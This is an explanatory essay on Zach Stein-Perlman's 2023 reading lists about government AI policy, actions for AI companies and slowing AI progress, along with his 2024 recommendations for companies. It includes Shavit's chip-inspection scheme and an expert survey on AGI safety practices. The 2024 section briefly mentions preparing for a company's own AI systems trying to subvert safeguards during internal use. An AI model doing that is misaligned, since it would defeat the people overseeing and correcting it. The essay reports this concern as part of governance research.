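# Zach Stein-Perlman's reading lists on AI policy and ideas for AI labs

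## What are these lists, and what view of AI strategy lies behind them?

Zach Stein-Perlman is a researcher in AI strategy and governance. In 2023 he published three annotated reading lists on reducing extreme risks from AI: one on government policy, one on what AI companies could do, and one on slowing AI progress. He posted all three on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people who work on AI risk publish. He also posted the first two on the EA Forum, the equivalent site for the effective altruism movement, which tries to find out how people can do the most good. He chose the sources largely with existential risk ("x-risk") in mind, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

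Stein-Perlman then worked at AI Impacts, a group that researches when very capable AI might arrive and what would follow from it. In its newsletter for April to June of that year, AI Impacts (2023) included the three lists in the quarter's work, along with his collection of AI companies' statements on public policy. He and his colleague Katja Grace were also writing up the group's 2022 survey of AI experts, and he had started a project on how to judge AI companies by the safety of their practices.

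The lists came out within a week of one another. LessWrong's post indexes for *Slowing Down AI* and *AI Governance* give 17 April 2023 as the date of both the slowing list, *Slowing AI*, and the policy list, *AI policy ideas*. Stein-Perlman (2023) followed with the company list, *Ideas for AI labs*, on 24 April. ("Lab" is the field's usual word for a company that develops the most capable AI models.) He dated his last revision of the company list 9 July 2023 and that of the policy list 10 July. The slowing list has no revision date. It belongs to a series of posts, also called *Slowing AI*, that he wrote as part of a project supported by AI Impacts.

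The policy list is titled "AI policy ideas: Reading list" on LessWrong and "List of lists of government AI policy ideas" on the EA Forum, with small differences in the entries. Stein-Perlman (2023) used the EA Forum title in *Slowing AI: Interventions*, the day after he posted the list. The EA Forum title fits only the opening section, which collects other people's lists of policy ideas. Most of the later sections contain single proposals and background material.

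### How a list works

An entry is usually just a linked title with its authors and year, though Stein-Perlman occasionally adds a remark, such as "This report is excellent". The headings and the order provide most of the guidance. *AI policy ideas* begins with existing lists, and he advises the reader to go carefully through the first five or so, note any ideas worth a closer look, and skip the rest. Sections on levers, desiderata and particular ideas follow, then newspaper and magazine articles and responses to government consultations. The company list has the same core sections on existing lists, levers, desiderata and ideas.

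A lever is a kind of power that an actor already has, such as a government's power to control exports or enforce competition law. The same power can serve opposite ends, so naming a lever does not amount to proposing a policy. In his short list of US government levers for slowing AI, for example, Stein-Perlman puts both visa vetting and expanded immigration under the migration of talent. Desiderata are properties that a good outcome or policy should have, stated without saying how to achieve them. He files documents like the OECD's AI principles under that heading in the policy list. An entry under "Ideas" is more complete than a lever or a desideratum, since it generally concerns a particular measure and its purpose.

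Stein-Perlman did not apply these distinctions very strictly. He included his own list of possible company actions in the company list's section on levers, but noted that it "may be more desiderata-y than lever-y".

Stein-Perlman roughly sorted some of the sources within sections by a mixture of relevance to existential risk, quality and influence, but said he sometimes "didn't bother". In the policy list, he struck through the sources he expected to be less useful. The list on slowing AI is in rough order of priority, both between subsections and within them.

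Stein-Perlman was unusually open that listing a source didn't mean he had read or endorsed it. He had read about half of the sources in *Slowing AI* and did not necessarily endorse them. He had read a smaller share of those in the section on racing between AI developers, and warned that many of them might be "off-point or bad". He had not even skimmed all the individual proposals in the policy list. In a footnote to the company list, he says he doesn't know whether a certain paper on watermarking is any good, and that readers shouldn't infer that he knows the others are good. A place near the top of a section, or a word of praise, is therefore better evidence of his opinion than inclusion alone.

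Some entries give an outside reader nothing to read. The slowing list names several unpublished drafts, and the only entry under its heading for coordination proposals is "Probably private docs". Under "Regulation" there is an ellipsis. These gaps show that part of the thinking on the subject was circulating in private in spring 2023.

Stein-Perlman described the company list as mostly for AI strategy researchers and "certainly not meant to be read cover to cover". The list includes a line telling companies to do more technical safety research, but he did not break down what that research should be.

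### Ten ways of looking at strategy

The closest thing to a theory behind the lists is "Framing AI strategy", a post that Stein-Perlman (2023) published on the AI Impacts site on 6 February 2023, two months before the lists. He warned that it was exploratory and "brainstormy". He uses "strategy" to mean research that informs interventions towards some goal, which includes forecasting and the research side of governance but not carrying out the interventions. AI strategy is this research when done by someone who thinks AI is important and wants it to go better. A frame is a way of approaching a problem that makes certain aspects of it stand out, along with certain ideas about what one needs to understand, what one's role is and what one can ignore.

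The post describes ten frames. A strategist can make a plan, look for affordances (possible actions to suggest to an actor), set intermediate goals, model a threat in causal detail, work backwards from futures that go well, develop tactics and policies, find ideas worth spreading, or explore and forecast. The other two are "nearcasting", Holden Karnofsky's term for reasoning as if transformative AI would arrive in a world much like today's, and "leverage", which means asking which possible futures one's work can improve most. The frames overlap a good deal, and Stein-Perlman did not try to rank them.

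He developed the idea of leverage further than most of the others. If two futures were equally likely, he would generally put more research into the one where human-level AI comes sooner, because people can foresee it better and later researchers can work on the one where it comes later. He also favoured research on futures where AI's abilities rise quickly once they start to rise, since the rest of the world would have less time to notice and plan.

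Stein-Perlman also suggests that a future is easiest to improve when good and bad outcomes are about equally likely. He supposes that each unit of work adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a good outcome. The probability *p* of that outcome then rises at a rate proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50 per cent. Relative to that peak, a future with probability *p* is 4*p*(1 − *p*) times as easy to improve. The factor is 0.36 at 10 per cent and about 0.04 at 1 per cent, so nearly hopeless futures (and nearly safe ones) deserve little effort. The rule fails when applied to an average of different futures. A future that is 1 per cent doomed and another that is 99 per cent doomed average to 50 per cent, yet neither is easy to improve. He listed this among the considerations that confused him most, and the formula is at best a rough guide.

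### From plans to possible actions

Planning is the frame closest to the reading lists. A plan, for Stein-Perlman, describes how the relevant kinds of actors would behave. A playbook is more ambitious and assigns a plan to each set of observations that one might make about the world. He judges a plan by its expected effect: trying to carry it out should improve important decisions. To make one, a strategist identifies actors whom somebody could influence, then works out:

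- which actions are open to those actors
- which of these actions would make things go better
- which incentives the actors face, where that matters
- how somebody could move them towards the better actions

The actors he names for AI are AI companies, states (especially the United States), standard-setting bodies, suppliers of computing power, and the AI risk and effective altruism communities. One can also start with a decision that seems important and ask who could change it.

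In a comment included in the post's footnotes, Eli Lifland recommended the more concrete approach of picking one person whose actions the research should inform, partly because the researcher can then ask that person whether it helped. Stein-Perlman agreed that this makes sense if the person acts as well as their information allows. But he feared that most people act in predictably poor ways and misjudge which subjects they most need to know about, so a strategist who only answers their questions would miss much of the possible improvement.

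The same worry about what people overlook lies behind the idea of affordances. An affordance, in a definition Stein-Perlman took from Alex Gray, is a possible action that someone could describe to an actor, who would then do something similar. The idea rests on a guess that there are probably excellent actions that governments or companies would happily take but would not think of or recognise on their own. Gray's example is the windfall clause, a promise by an AI company to share extremely large profits widely. A company is unlikely to invent such a clause but can fairly easily adopt an existing one.

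Katja Grace gave a reason to believe the guess. She suggested that in most situations people fail to notice most of what they could do, and that the few actions they do notice are ones they have seen others take. Her example was the Asilomar Conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on precautions for research with recombinant DNA. After it, other scientists could think of doing "something like the Asilomar Conference". Grace offered this as a guess, based on everyday observation. If she is right, just writing an option down and circulating it has some value, no matter who does it.

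Stein-Perlman proposed finding affordances by listing the kinds of action open to an actor and then looking for new plans within the list. He made two such lists because he had seen nothing like them. *Affordances for states* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) records that the list for states had already appeared on the AI Impacts wiki on 25 January. That list has eleven main items. States can regulate, nationalise companies on their territory, fund research on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo projects, build up military and cyber capabilities, or make treaties. They can also change what others believe by sharing information or expressing attitudes that others will follow. The list describes powers without recommending their use, including the power to disrupt or attack people, companies or states abroad.

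The list for AI companies is much longer. Some items are ordinary business decisions with strategic effects: whether to deploy a system, whether to publish research that helps everyone build more capable models, how to attract talent and money. Others concern relations between companies. A company could let a rival or an outside auditor inspect it, merge with a competitor, bind itself to share the gains from AI, or commit to stopping its own project and assisting another. Companies can also take internal measures, such as improving security and writing a plan for alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Stein-Perlman introduces all of these as things companies can do "or choose not to do", and for several of them, like drawing more investment into big AI projects, holding back may well be safer.

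Both lists consist of broad kinds of action, which makes them closer to catalogues of levers than to affordances in Gray's sense, which are specific enough to hand to somebody. Stein-Perlman wrote that lists like these might help a reader notice good tactics, but that a survey of familiar behaviour will not contain an innovative affordance, which is by definition not yet part of what the actor does. He thought a record of what similar actors had done in the past might help, and he regarded the whole frame as a complement to the standard method of reasoning backwards from goals.

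### Which planning steps the reading lists serve

The three lists look like material for parts of the planning procedure in "Framing AI strategy". The match below is an interpretation. The best evidence for it is that all three lists cite the post's section on affordances in their sections on levers.

| Planning step | What the reading lists offer |
|---|---|
| Choose the actors | Governments in the policy list, AI companies in the company list |
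| What could they do? | The sections on levers and on ideas |
| What would be good for them to do? | The sections on desiderata, and in part the ordering and remarks |
| What are their incentives? | Little, apart from the slowing list's section on racing and coordination |
| How can others move them? | Little, mainly sources on explaining AI risk to companies and researchers |

The slowing list fits least well, because it starts from a goal and covers every actor who might advance it. Stein-Perlman recommended asking both how an actor could achieve a given goal and how it could use a given ability, since each question may reveal actions that the other doesn't.

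On this reading, the lists are strongest on what actors could do. They also partly avoid a limit Stein-Perlman had found in his own catalogues, since a published proposal can describe something that no government or company has yet tried. They are weaker on what would be good to do, offering a rough order and a few words of praise but hardly any argument. He described this as the harder problem. He had said that a lack of knowledge about what specifically people should do was holding back useful work, and he complained in a footnote that the field did too much unfocused exploration, citing most of the work of AI Impacts, his employer, as an example.

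## Which government policies and ways of slowing AI did they gather?

Anyone who opens *AI policy ideas* to find every proposal for an international body has to hunt for them, because Stein-Perlman mostly didn't sort the proposals by subject. (In a note to himself under the post, he wondered whether he should.) Most of the single proposals belong to one of these families:

- Compute monitoring, or tracking the chips and computing power ("compute") that companies use to train models. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to verify rules on large training runs, and Whittlestone and Clark (2021) discuss how governments should monitor AI development more generally.
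- Licensing or a new agency. Korinek (2021) makes the case for an agency to regulate advanced AI.
- Standards. O'Keefe and colleagues (2022) write on technical safety standards, and the AI company Anthropic (2023) asks for more investment in NIST, the US standards agency.
- Liability. Villasenor (2019) covers product liability law, as a way to deal with harm from AI.
- Incident reporting. The one entry is a database of AI incidents from the Partnership on AI.
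- Antitrust. Hua and Belfield (2021) look for ways to reconcile competition law with cooperation between AI developers.
- Immigration. Huang and Arnold (2020) write on the global competition for AI talent.
- International bodies. Miailhe (2018) wants an intergovernmental panel on AI, and Marcus and Reuel (2023), in *The Economist*, an international agency.

### The lists he put first

The first list he told readers to study, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), calls for relatively little government action. The paper aims to let outsiders check AI companies' claims about the safety, security, fairness and privacy of their systems. It compares this with air travel, where passengers trust the laws, norms and institutions around aircraft makers more than the makers' publicity.

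Their ten recommendations include research on outside audits, "red teaming" (looking for ways a system could fail or be misused), rewards for people who report flaws, and sharing information about incidents. Others concern audit trails, secure chips and very precise measurement of the compute a single project uses. Only the tenth, that public funding bodies pay for far more compute for academics, is aimed specifically at government. Most of the others are for AI developers.

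The second list is much more about state power. Luke Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and sat on Anthropic's board. His *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), published on the same day as Stein-Perlman's list, suggests that the US government license both large clusters of chips and the development of "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones. It also suggests restricting the export of such models and requiring strong information security and tests by an independent auditor. Chips would have built-in security features, and large clusters would have an emergency off switch. The remaining ideas are funding for safety and security research, mandatory incident reports, clearer liability, and an antitrust exemption for companies that work together on safety and security.

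Several of these measures depend on one another. Muehlhauser thought that if nobody tracked chips, undeclared compute could defeat the other measures, and that security rules would be hard to apply without licences for frontier models. But he explained little of his reasoning and said the post shouldn't convince anyone. He also warned that any of the ideas might be harmful and that, as far as he knew, nobody had worked one out in enough detail to implement immediately.

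The two lists also conflict on at least one point. Brundage and colleagues wanted academics to have more compute to verify industry claims. Muehlhauser deliberately left out a similar measure, a national research cloud, because he guessed that it would speed up AI research and allow more people to train dangerously large models. The disagreement depends largely on whether wider access would mainly bring scrutiny or danger, and Stein-Perlman placed the two sources next to each other without comment.

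The third entry collects opinions. Räuker and Aird carried out Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* in October and November 2022, on a commission from Open Philanthropy. They approached 229 people whom they believed to be knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, which gives great weight to the far future. 107 responded, or 47 per cent. The survey asked for:

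- a "theory of victory", meaning the respondent's main plan for how humanity could manage very powerful AI
- how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, and which others they would add
- how high they thought the risk of existential catastrophe from AI was
- when they expected "transformative" AI

An intermediate goal is narrower than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but broader than a particular intervention. Developing cheaper malaria vaccines would be an example from global health. Readers at first had to request access to the results. Rethink Priorities later opened the folder to anyone with the link but kept its policy on sharing the contents. The survey shows which goals people in this field favoured just before ChatGPT came out, but not whether those goals would work.

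Stein-Perlman also put the Future of Life Institute's "Policymaking in the Pause" in the slowing list. The reading after it, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), has the fullest treatment of licensing. It says that licences might burden the developers of existing models too heavily, but could be justified if models began to pose severe risks to public safety. One option is to require a licence to release a model widely, which a company would keep by showing that it met safety standards. This is closest to how other high-risk industries work, but it may come too late for AI because someone could steal or leak a model before its release. The paper therefore suggests that licences for development might be a useful complement.

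*Certified Safe* (2024) reports that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and RAND's chief executive Jason Matheny spoke in favour of licensing before the US Senate, and that senators Blumenthal and Hawley included it in their framework for an AI law. But it also notes that nobody had both set out a detailed scheme for approving frontier AI and assessed whether it would work, so Muehlhauser's complaint about missing detail still held for licensing more than a year later.

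### How Shavit would verify rules on training

Shavit's proposal is far more specific. A government that bans certain training runs can't recognise one from outside the building, because harmful and harmless models need the same hardware. Shavit left the content of the rule open. It might limit the compute for a run, restrict the data, or require approval above some threshold. The check itself would work like this:

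1. At random moments, firmware on each chip copies the piece of the model's weights in the chip's memory. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts.) The copy goes into the owner's storage. The chip keeps a hash, a short code that in practice only this copy could produce.
2. The owner keeps a "training transcript" of every run, with the data in order, the settings and periodic checkpoints of the weights. The inspector gets only hashes of the transcript.
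3. Inspectors pick chips at random from an international directory of owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the owner must supply a transcript that accounts for it. On a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, they rerun short stretches of training between checkpoints and see whether the results roughly match. The inspector never sees the raw data.
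5. If the transcript is genuine, programs on the same cluster can test whether the run broke the rule.

The moments in step 1 have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights. The directory looks feasible because fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make suitable chips in 2023.

Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would need to examine. If a randomly chosen chip has a chance *q* of holding evidence of the forbidden run, a sample of log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*) chips gives a probability *p* of finding at least one that does. With ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, and a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations, a run that reaches the threshold in 30 days needs roughly 1,270 chips, or one in 7,900. A chip that saves a snapshot every ten days on average has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in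 that time, so *q* is about 1 in 8,300. For a 90 per cent chance of detection, inspectors would need to examine about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year.

That would take 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries keep to their nuclear commitments, had 280 in 2021. The guarantee only covers runs that reach at least twice the threshold, since earlier snapshots don't incriminate anyone. Bigger runs take far fewer inspections to catch. With ten million H100s in the world, catching every run the size of GPT-3's would take 2.4 million inspections a year, while catching every run about 40,000 times larger would take 58.

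Step 4 is the weak point, because nobody had a provably secure way to tell a genuine transcript from a forged one, and researchers had already fooled an earlier version of the technique. Detecting forgeries is even harder in Shavit's scheme, because the forger has the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original training. Hundreds of thousands of chips were also already in use, many without the necessary security features. And once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy it without anyone noticing. Shavit presented the scheme as a design with open problems, which seems right.

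Stein-Perlman put the paper in four places. In the policy list, he cited its discussion section among the lists of ideas. That section suggests early steps: chipmakers could improve security features, governments could track chip sales, and companies could practise inspections. He also put the whole paper first under "Ideas", as a single proposal. In *Slowing AI*, it appears under auditing and certification, as a way for companies or states to prove to one another that they are keeping a promise, and under compute governance, which aims to control something AI developers need.

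### The gap on international agreements

Stein-Perlman admitted that the policy list was "largely missing policy levers beyond domestic policy", by which he meant international relations, international organisations and standards. The list has some entries on the last two, so it mostly lacked depth. In a footnote he called international agreements "particularly important and neglected", but the one source he offered, Baker's 2023 study of what nuclear arms control can teach about AI treaties, did not focus on policy ideas. Oliver Guest agreed that there were no amazing sources.

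This probably had as much to do with the literature as with Stein-Perlman's reading. Muehlhauser left new multilateral agreements out of his twelve ideas because he had not seen one he expected to be both feasible and effective. He guessed that the US should adopt a good policy first and then persuade other countries to join, as it had done with its October 2022 chip export controls. Stein-Perlman recommended Matthijs Maas's draft review of the field for its section on government levers. That draft seems to have become *Advanced AI governance*, which also found more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals.

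On 30 October 2023, Stein-Perlman noted that he hadn't updated the list in months and that there was "lots of new stuff", including material around the UK's AI summit.

### What the slowing list contains

The literature on slowing AI was smaller still. Stein-Perlman began his list on the subject by saying that little research focused on whether or how to slow AI progress, and many of the list's sources come from neighbouring subjects. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a 2022 AI Impacts essay by Katja Grace, does address the question and goes through common objections to slowing down. One objection is that fast progress may be safer, either because it would be smoother or because safety work is most useful just before dangerous systems arrive.

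The list gives general sources first, then possible interventions, grouped under making AI risk clear to companies and researchers, transparency and coordination, compute governance, standards, regulation, publication practices, and favouring safer paths of development. Later sections cover actors' levers, racing between developers, and technological restraint (cases where people held back from a technology). Stein-Perlman ended with ten people who might be helpful to talk to, starting with himself, but warned that "there are no experts on slowing AI". He also suspected a small bias, since people who write about slowing AI are probably more optimistic about it than others.

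Stein-Perlman gave his own list of options in *Slowing AI: Interventions*. Many would help AI companies slow down willingly. For example, safety research could show them what is risky, and audits and whistleblowing could let rivals trust one another. Others would reduce companies' access to compute, data, talent, outside research or AI tools for doing research. Someone could buy up compute to raise its price in the short term. Grace suggested a journal that would verify results and announce that they exist without giving the details, much as Leó Szilárd and others had tried to keep nuclear research from helping Germany in the 1940s.

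Stein-Perlman called the catalogue poorly organised and did not necessarily endorse what was in it. He also pointed out that its main ambiguity is who would carry out each intervention, which makes it hard to use as advice. The plan he found promising at the time was more definite. It was to develop model evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities or tendencies, and get the leading AI companies to agree to them.

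### When slowing AI helps and when it backfires

In the introduction to the *Slowing AI* series, Stein-Perlman wrote that some ways of slowing AI would be great and others bad. He considered his "Foundations" post by far the best source on how to tell them apart.

Stein-Perlman thought extra time was most valuable during "crunch time", the period when very powerful AI is near and decisions about it matter most. Researchers could then study more relevant models, risks would be easier to demonstrate, and a company could spend longer making a particular system safe. But a temporary slowdown now might shorten this period. Suppose a company would normally increase its training compute tenfold each year, but a rule limits it to doubling. After two years, it has 4 times its original compute instead of 100 times. When the rule ends, the company scales up faster than it otherwise would have, until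 it has closed much of the gap. Powerful AI still arrives later, but crunch time is shorter.

It also matters who slows down. A measure that mostly holds back careful companies makes it more likely that careless ones will build the most dangerous systems. One that holds back the leaders lets others catch up and so increases multipolarity, which for Stein-Perlman means more companies near the frontier with smaller gaps between them. Coordination then becomes harder. In September 2023 he applied these considerations to seven scenarios in *How to think about slowing AI*:

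| Scenario | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| All dangerous AI slows equally, as if by magic | Great | More time overall and more crunch time |
| Leading companies slow together in crunch time | Great | They use their lead when time is worth most |
| Strong global treaty | Great | Stops unsafe development everywhere, unless the treaty collapses |
| Strong US regulation | Good | Stops it within US reach, but the frontier could move elsewhere |
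| One careful leading company slows alone now | Bad | It falls behind and loses its influence |
| Leading companies slow together now | Bad | They use up the lead they would need later |
| US moratorium now | Bad | Progress rebounds after a short one, and foreign companies overtake during a long one |

The verdicts depend heavily on Stein-Perlman's view that the leading companies, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and maybe Anthropic, were relatively safety-conscious. If they weren't, protecting their lead would be worth much less. He also set aside which scenarios were realistic. A commenter objected that in politics, how people pursue a goal determines what they get. Stein-Perlman replied that looking at end states was insufficient but a necessary first step.

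Another commenter on the series doubted that one country could achieve much alone. Stein-Perlman had suggested that the US government might track hardware and restrict training compute, perhaps as a step towards a stable system for auditing all large training runs. The commenter thought such measures would have to start almost simultaneously worldwide. India, Japan and Korea would probably have to join as well as the bigger powers, and any of them could stall or withdraw. Stein-Perlman ended the exchange by saying he saw no important disagreement.

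In his September post, Stein-Perlman argued that US regulation works if a large coalition joins, or if export controls deny compute to companies outside the coalition. If those companies take the lead anyway, he thought, the regulation was probably worse than nothing. A commenter countered that even a US moratorium could set a precedent for treaties, because the US was a year or two ahead. Stein-Perlman accepted that domestic policy can lead to international law.

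In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, assesses the letter's claims and then proposes specific measures for governments. *America First* returns to the commenter's question about acting alone. It starts from the claim that only the US can currently produce a frontier model, and notes that the case for coordinating with China first depends on China being able to overtake the US. Stein-Perlman's worry about a long US moratorium also depends on China being able to do so.

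## Which actions for AI companies did they gather, and how did the advice change?

*Ideas for AI labs*, the 2023 list for AI companies, is easier to search than the policy list because Stein-Perlman sorted its proposals by subject. He used headings for coordination, transparency, publication practices, structured access and governance structure, and put everything else under "Miscellanea", the longest section.

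### What the company list contains

The list begins with coordination. The main proposal is that companies agree not to train or deploy dangerous AI, and the other entries are model evaluations and safety standards. Stein-Perlman added in a footnote that coordination can also mean avoiding a race to the bottom or sharing some of the benefits and risks.

Under the next heading he wrote that "transparency enables coordination (and some regulation)". He didn't elaborate, but the reasoning is familiar from arms control. A company that holds back a dangerous model gives up money and perhaps its lead, and achieves little if a rival quietly builds the same thing. So it will want a way to check on the rival before agreeing to hold back. A regulator needs much the same information to enforce a rule.

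That may be why he listed more sources on transparency than on any other kind of action, many of them about auditing and certification. Mökander and colleagues (2023) suggest auditing the company that makes a language model, the model itself and the products built on it. Schuett (2023) argues that AI companies need an internal audit team. Other sources cover ways for an outsider to learn one fact from private data without seeing the rest, and the list also includes Shavit's scheme for inspecting chips. Model evaluations appear under both coordination and transparency, which makes sense because a test for dangerous abilities can show a company when to stop and can also reassure its rivals. His sources on evaluations came from DeepMind and ARC Evals, which later renamed itself METR.

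He wanted much less openness about how to build powerful models. He wrote that companies should minimise or delay the spread of their capabilities research (research that makes AI more capable). The heading on structured access covers a compromise, in which people use or study a model under controlled conditions without receiving its weights. Bucknall and Trager (2023), for instance, discuss what kinds of access outside researchers need.

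The heading on governance structure has only two sources. One covers how to design an AI ethics board. The other is an essay by Holden Karnofsky, which Stein-Perlman thought had "relevant discussion but not really recommendations".

Many of the miscellaneous items are bare instructions, such as to report incidents and improve security. He mentioned a private reading list on security but said it had little about what companies should actually do. He gave sources for bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and for the windfall clause. He also said companies should "pay the alignment tax", which means accepting the extra burden of making a critical model pursue its developers' aims. Some items concern other companies, such as helping safer ones advance faster than the rest and preventing new leaders from appearing.

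He gave the most space to planning. He thought a company should work out what would be good to do, commit to it publicly, do it and then demonstrate that it has. He wanted plans for misuse, alignment, deployment, dealing with governments, using crunch time well, and getting from powerful AI to a good long-term future. But the entries are little more than titles. Under plans for dealing with other companies, he listed only "Sharing", "Stopping", "Merging" and "More".

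Stein-Perlman deliberately left the details of technical safety work out of the list. He was excited about most of the ideas he included, but "not excited about" watermarking, which means hiding a mark in a model or its output so that others can trace it.

### The survey he called the best collection

Stein-Perlman put *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) at the top of the company list, calling it "excellent" and "the best collection of ideas for labs". It reports a survey of how far experts agreed with 50 statements about what companies building artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Stein-Perlman must have added the paper in a revision, because the survey opened two days after he first posted the list. He counted 100 ideas in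 the paper: the 50 statements and another 50 practices that respondents suggested.

The researchers invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded. The statements came from companies' existing and planned practices, the literature, and discussions with experts and colleagues. Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds a statement.

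Agreement was very high. The average score was 1.39, and for an average statement 85 per cent of respondents agreed and under 5 per cent disagreed. These were the five highest and five lowest scores:

| An AI company should | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deploying a powerful model | 1.9 |
| Test its models for dangerous abilities | 1.9 |
| Commission third-party audits of its models | 1.8 |
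| Restrict how people can use powerful models | 1.8 |
| Commission outside red teams | 1.8 |
| Notify a state before deploying a powerful model | 0.9 |
| Notify people whom the model will harm | 0.9 |
| Let researchers from other AI companies examine a model before release | 0.7 |
| Avoid deploying models much more capable than any existing ones | 0.6 |
| Notify other AI companies before deploying a powerful model | 0.4 |

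Notifying other companies was the only practice that most respondents didn't support. The published percentages imply that 16 of the 38 people who answered agreed with it. Stein-Perlman's list puts coordination first, but two of the three least popular practices involve being open with competitors. Company staff favored scrutiny by rivals more than respondents in academia and civil society did, with an average of 1.2 against 0.3 and 0.2. They were less keen on pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous abilities (1.4, against 1.9 for everyone else). With so few respondents, neither difference was statistically significant.

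The statement that companies should treat internal use of a model like an external release, including a risk assessment beforehand, also scored low, averaging 1.0 and coming 45th. That low score looks more important now than it did in 2023.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was small and probably biased towards experts they already knew. They mostly sought people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and those who answered may have differed from those who didn't. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and none at OpenAI. The named respondents also include Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Toby Shevlane, who all wrote other sources on Stein-Perlman's lists, so the survey is hardly an independent check on the rest of his reading.

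The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, later had two evaluators assess the paper. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that both rated it highly, and that a minor conflict of interest affected one of the evaluations. The main criticism came from an evaluator quoted in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"*, who objected that the statements mostly capture "agreement in principle" and don't make respondents face the trade-offs of real governance by asking, for example, whether they would still support red teaming or audits that significantly delayed a product.

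The other evaluator noted that the survey was partly circular, because the researchers had drawn some statements from the companies' own practices and then asked company staff whether they approved of them. Another complaint was that the survey couldn't support the paper's conclusion that companies need to improve their risk management.

Schuett and colleagues had already suspected that abstract wording raised agreement, but considered this "a feature, not a bug", because others could work out the details once they knew which practices had broad support. That is a fair defence of the survey as a first step, but a company using it would have 50 good things to do and no way to tell which are worth a serious sacrifice.

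### A shorter list, with costs

When the 2023 list came out, the commenter Geoffrey Miller suggested that busy people would be much more likely to read three or four short pieces that took perhaps 40 minutes in total. Stein-Perlman replied that such a list would also be good but would serve a different purpose. In October 2024 he published something closer to Miller's suggestion, *What AI companies should do: Some rough ideas*, which makes ten recommendations and can be read in one sitting.

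He argued that some of the actions would make a company less competitive, but that a responsible company should take them even if its competitors don't, because the gain in safety is worth the loss. If companies acted together, they could give up more. He would have asked irresponsible companies mainly to be transparent and to take steps towards becoming responsible. He admitted that the post was incomplete and mostly didn't justify the actions. He didn't say that the actions were ranked, though he moved less important and more speculative ideas to a footnote.

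Security, which had been a single line in 2023, now came first and had the most detail. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to be able to adopt "extreme security", meaning protection against top-priority operations by the most capable states, within about three months. His example of reasonable upper limits was $10 billion to set it up, another $10 billion a year and a 75 per cent slowdown in research. Companies didn't need to operate this way yet, but they should be able to before AI could massively accelerate AI research, which he thought might happen as early as 2027.

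The deadline exists because someone who stole such a model could use it to build better ones. A US company could then no longer slow down by itself and keep its lead, and agreements that depend on few people having the technology would fail. Stein-Perlman worried that it would not be enough for a company to promise not to create a very dangerous model until it can protect the weights, because the preparations would take too long, partly because they probably involve physical changes to data centres. An unprepared company would have to go ahead unsafely or pause while less scrupulous ones raced on. He suggested starting with the physical changes, since AI would later be able to help with much of the other security work.

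He applied the proposal to weights and code, but not necessarily to a company's research secrets. Protecting those secrets would restrict what staff could discuss with outsiders, and he feared this might make it harder for staff to think clearly.

Stein-Perlman also wanted companies to prepare in case their own AI systems try to subvert safeguards during internal use. To prevent misuse by customers, he said, companies should test models before release and share the results. They should also keep the weights of possibly dangerous models to themselves, and release a model more narrowly if a wider release carries a substantial risk of catastrophe.

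His recommendation on outside review was more demanding than the survey's statement about audits. He thought that by the time AI can triple the speed of research and development, a company should be ready to show external auditors its risk assessments and deployment plans, and to give them more information when they ask. The auditors would publish a summary judging how well the company is doing and estimating the overall risk.

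Stein-Perlman's plan for AGI, which he defined here as AI that can make top human scientists obsolete, fills in some of the empty headings from 2023. The best plan he had heard was to build AI systems trustworthy enough that people could defer to them on what to do next, and to assume that this takes five to ten years after AGI. To get that time, the company would have to persuade the US government to stop anyone from building far more powerful systems. AGI could help by providing benefits to offer other countries and ways to put pressure on them. The plan therefore relies heavily on government cooperation, even though the post is about what a company should do alone. He credited most of it to Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher. He rejected the alternative of solving AI safety completely and then handing control to a democratic process, because he expected the safety work to take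 years after superintelligence became possible, and by then somebody else would probably have built it.

His remaining recommendations were cheaper:

- do safety research and share it, and give outside safety researchers deeper access to released models
- inform policymakers about what AI can do, and don't obstruct good policy
- let staff discuss their views on AI risk inside and outside the company, apart from confidential information
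- describe the worst plausible outcome from AI in public and say how likely it is
- use "if-then" planning, which means deciding in advance which safety measures will follow from which dangerous abilities or warning signs

If-then planning was meant to suit people who disagree about the risks. People who expect warning signs get a promise of action, and those who expect none believe the promised action will never be required.

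### What changed between 2023 and 2024

| Subject | 2023 list | 2024 post |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination between companies | First heading under "Ideas" | Mostly set aside in favour of acting alone |
| Security | One line, with no usable source | First recommendation, with a deadline and example costs |
| Outside review | Many sources on auditing | Auditors see the plans and publish an estimate of risk |
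| Plans for powerful AI | A list of plans that companies should make | Outline of one plan |
| AI systems that might subvert safeguards | Technical work left out | A recommendation of its own |
| Capabilities research, internal governance | Separate headings | A footnote |
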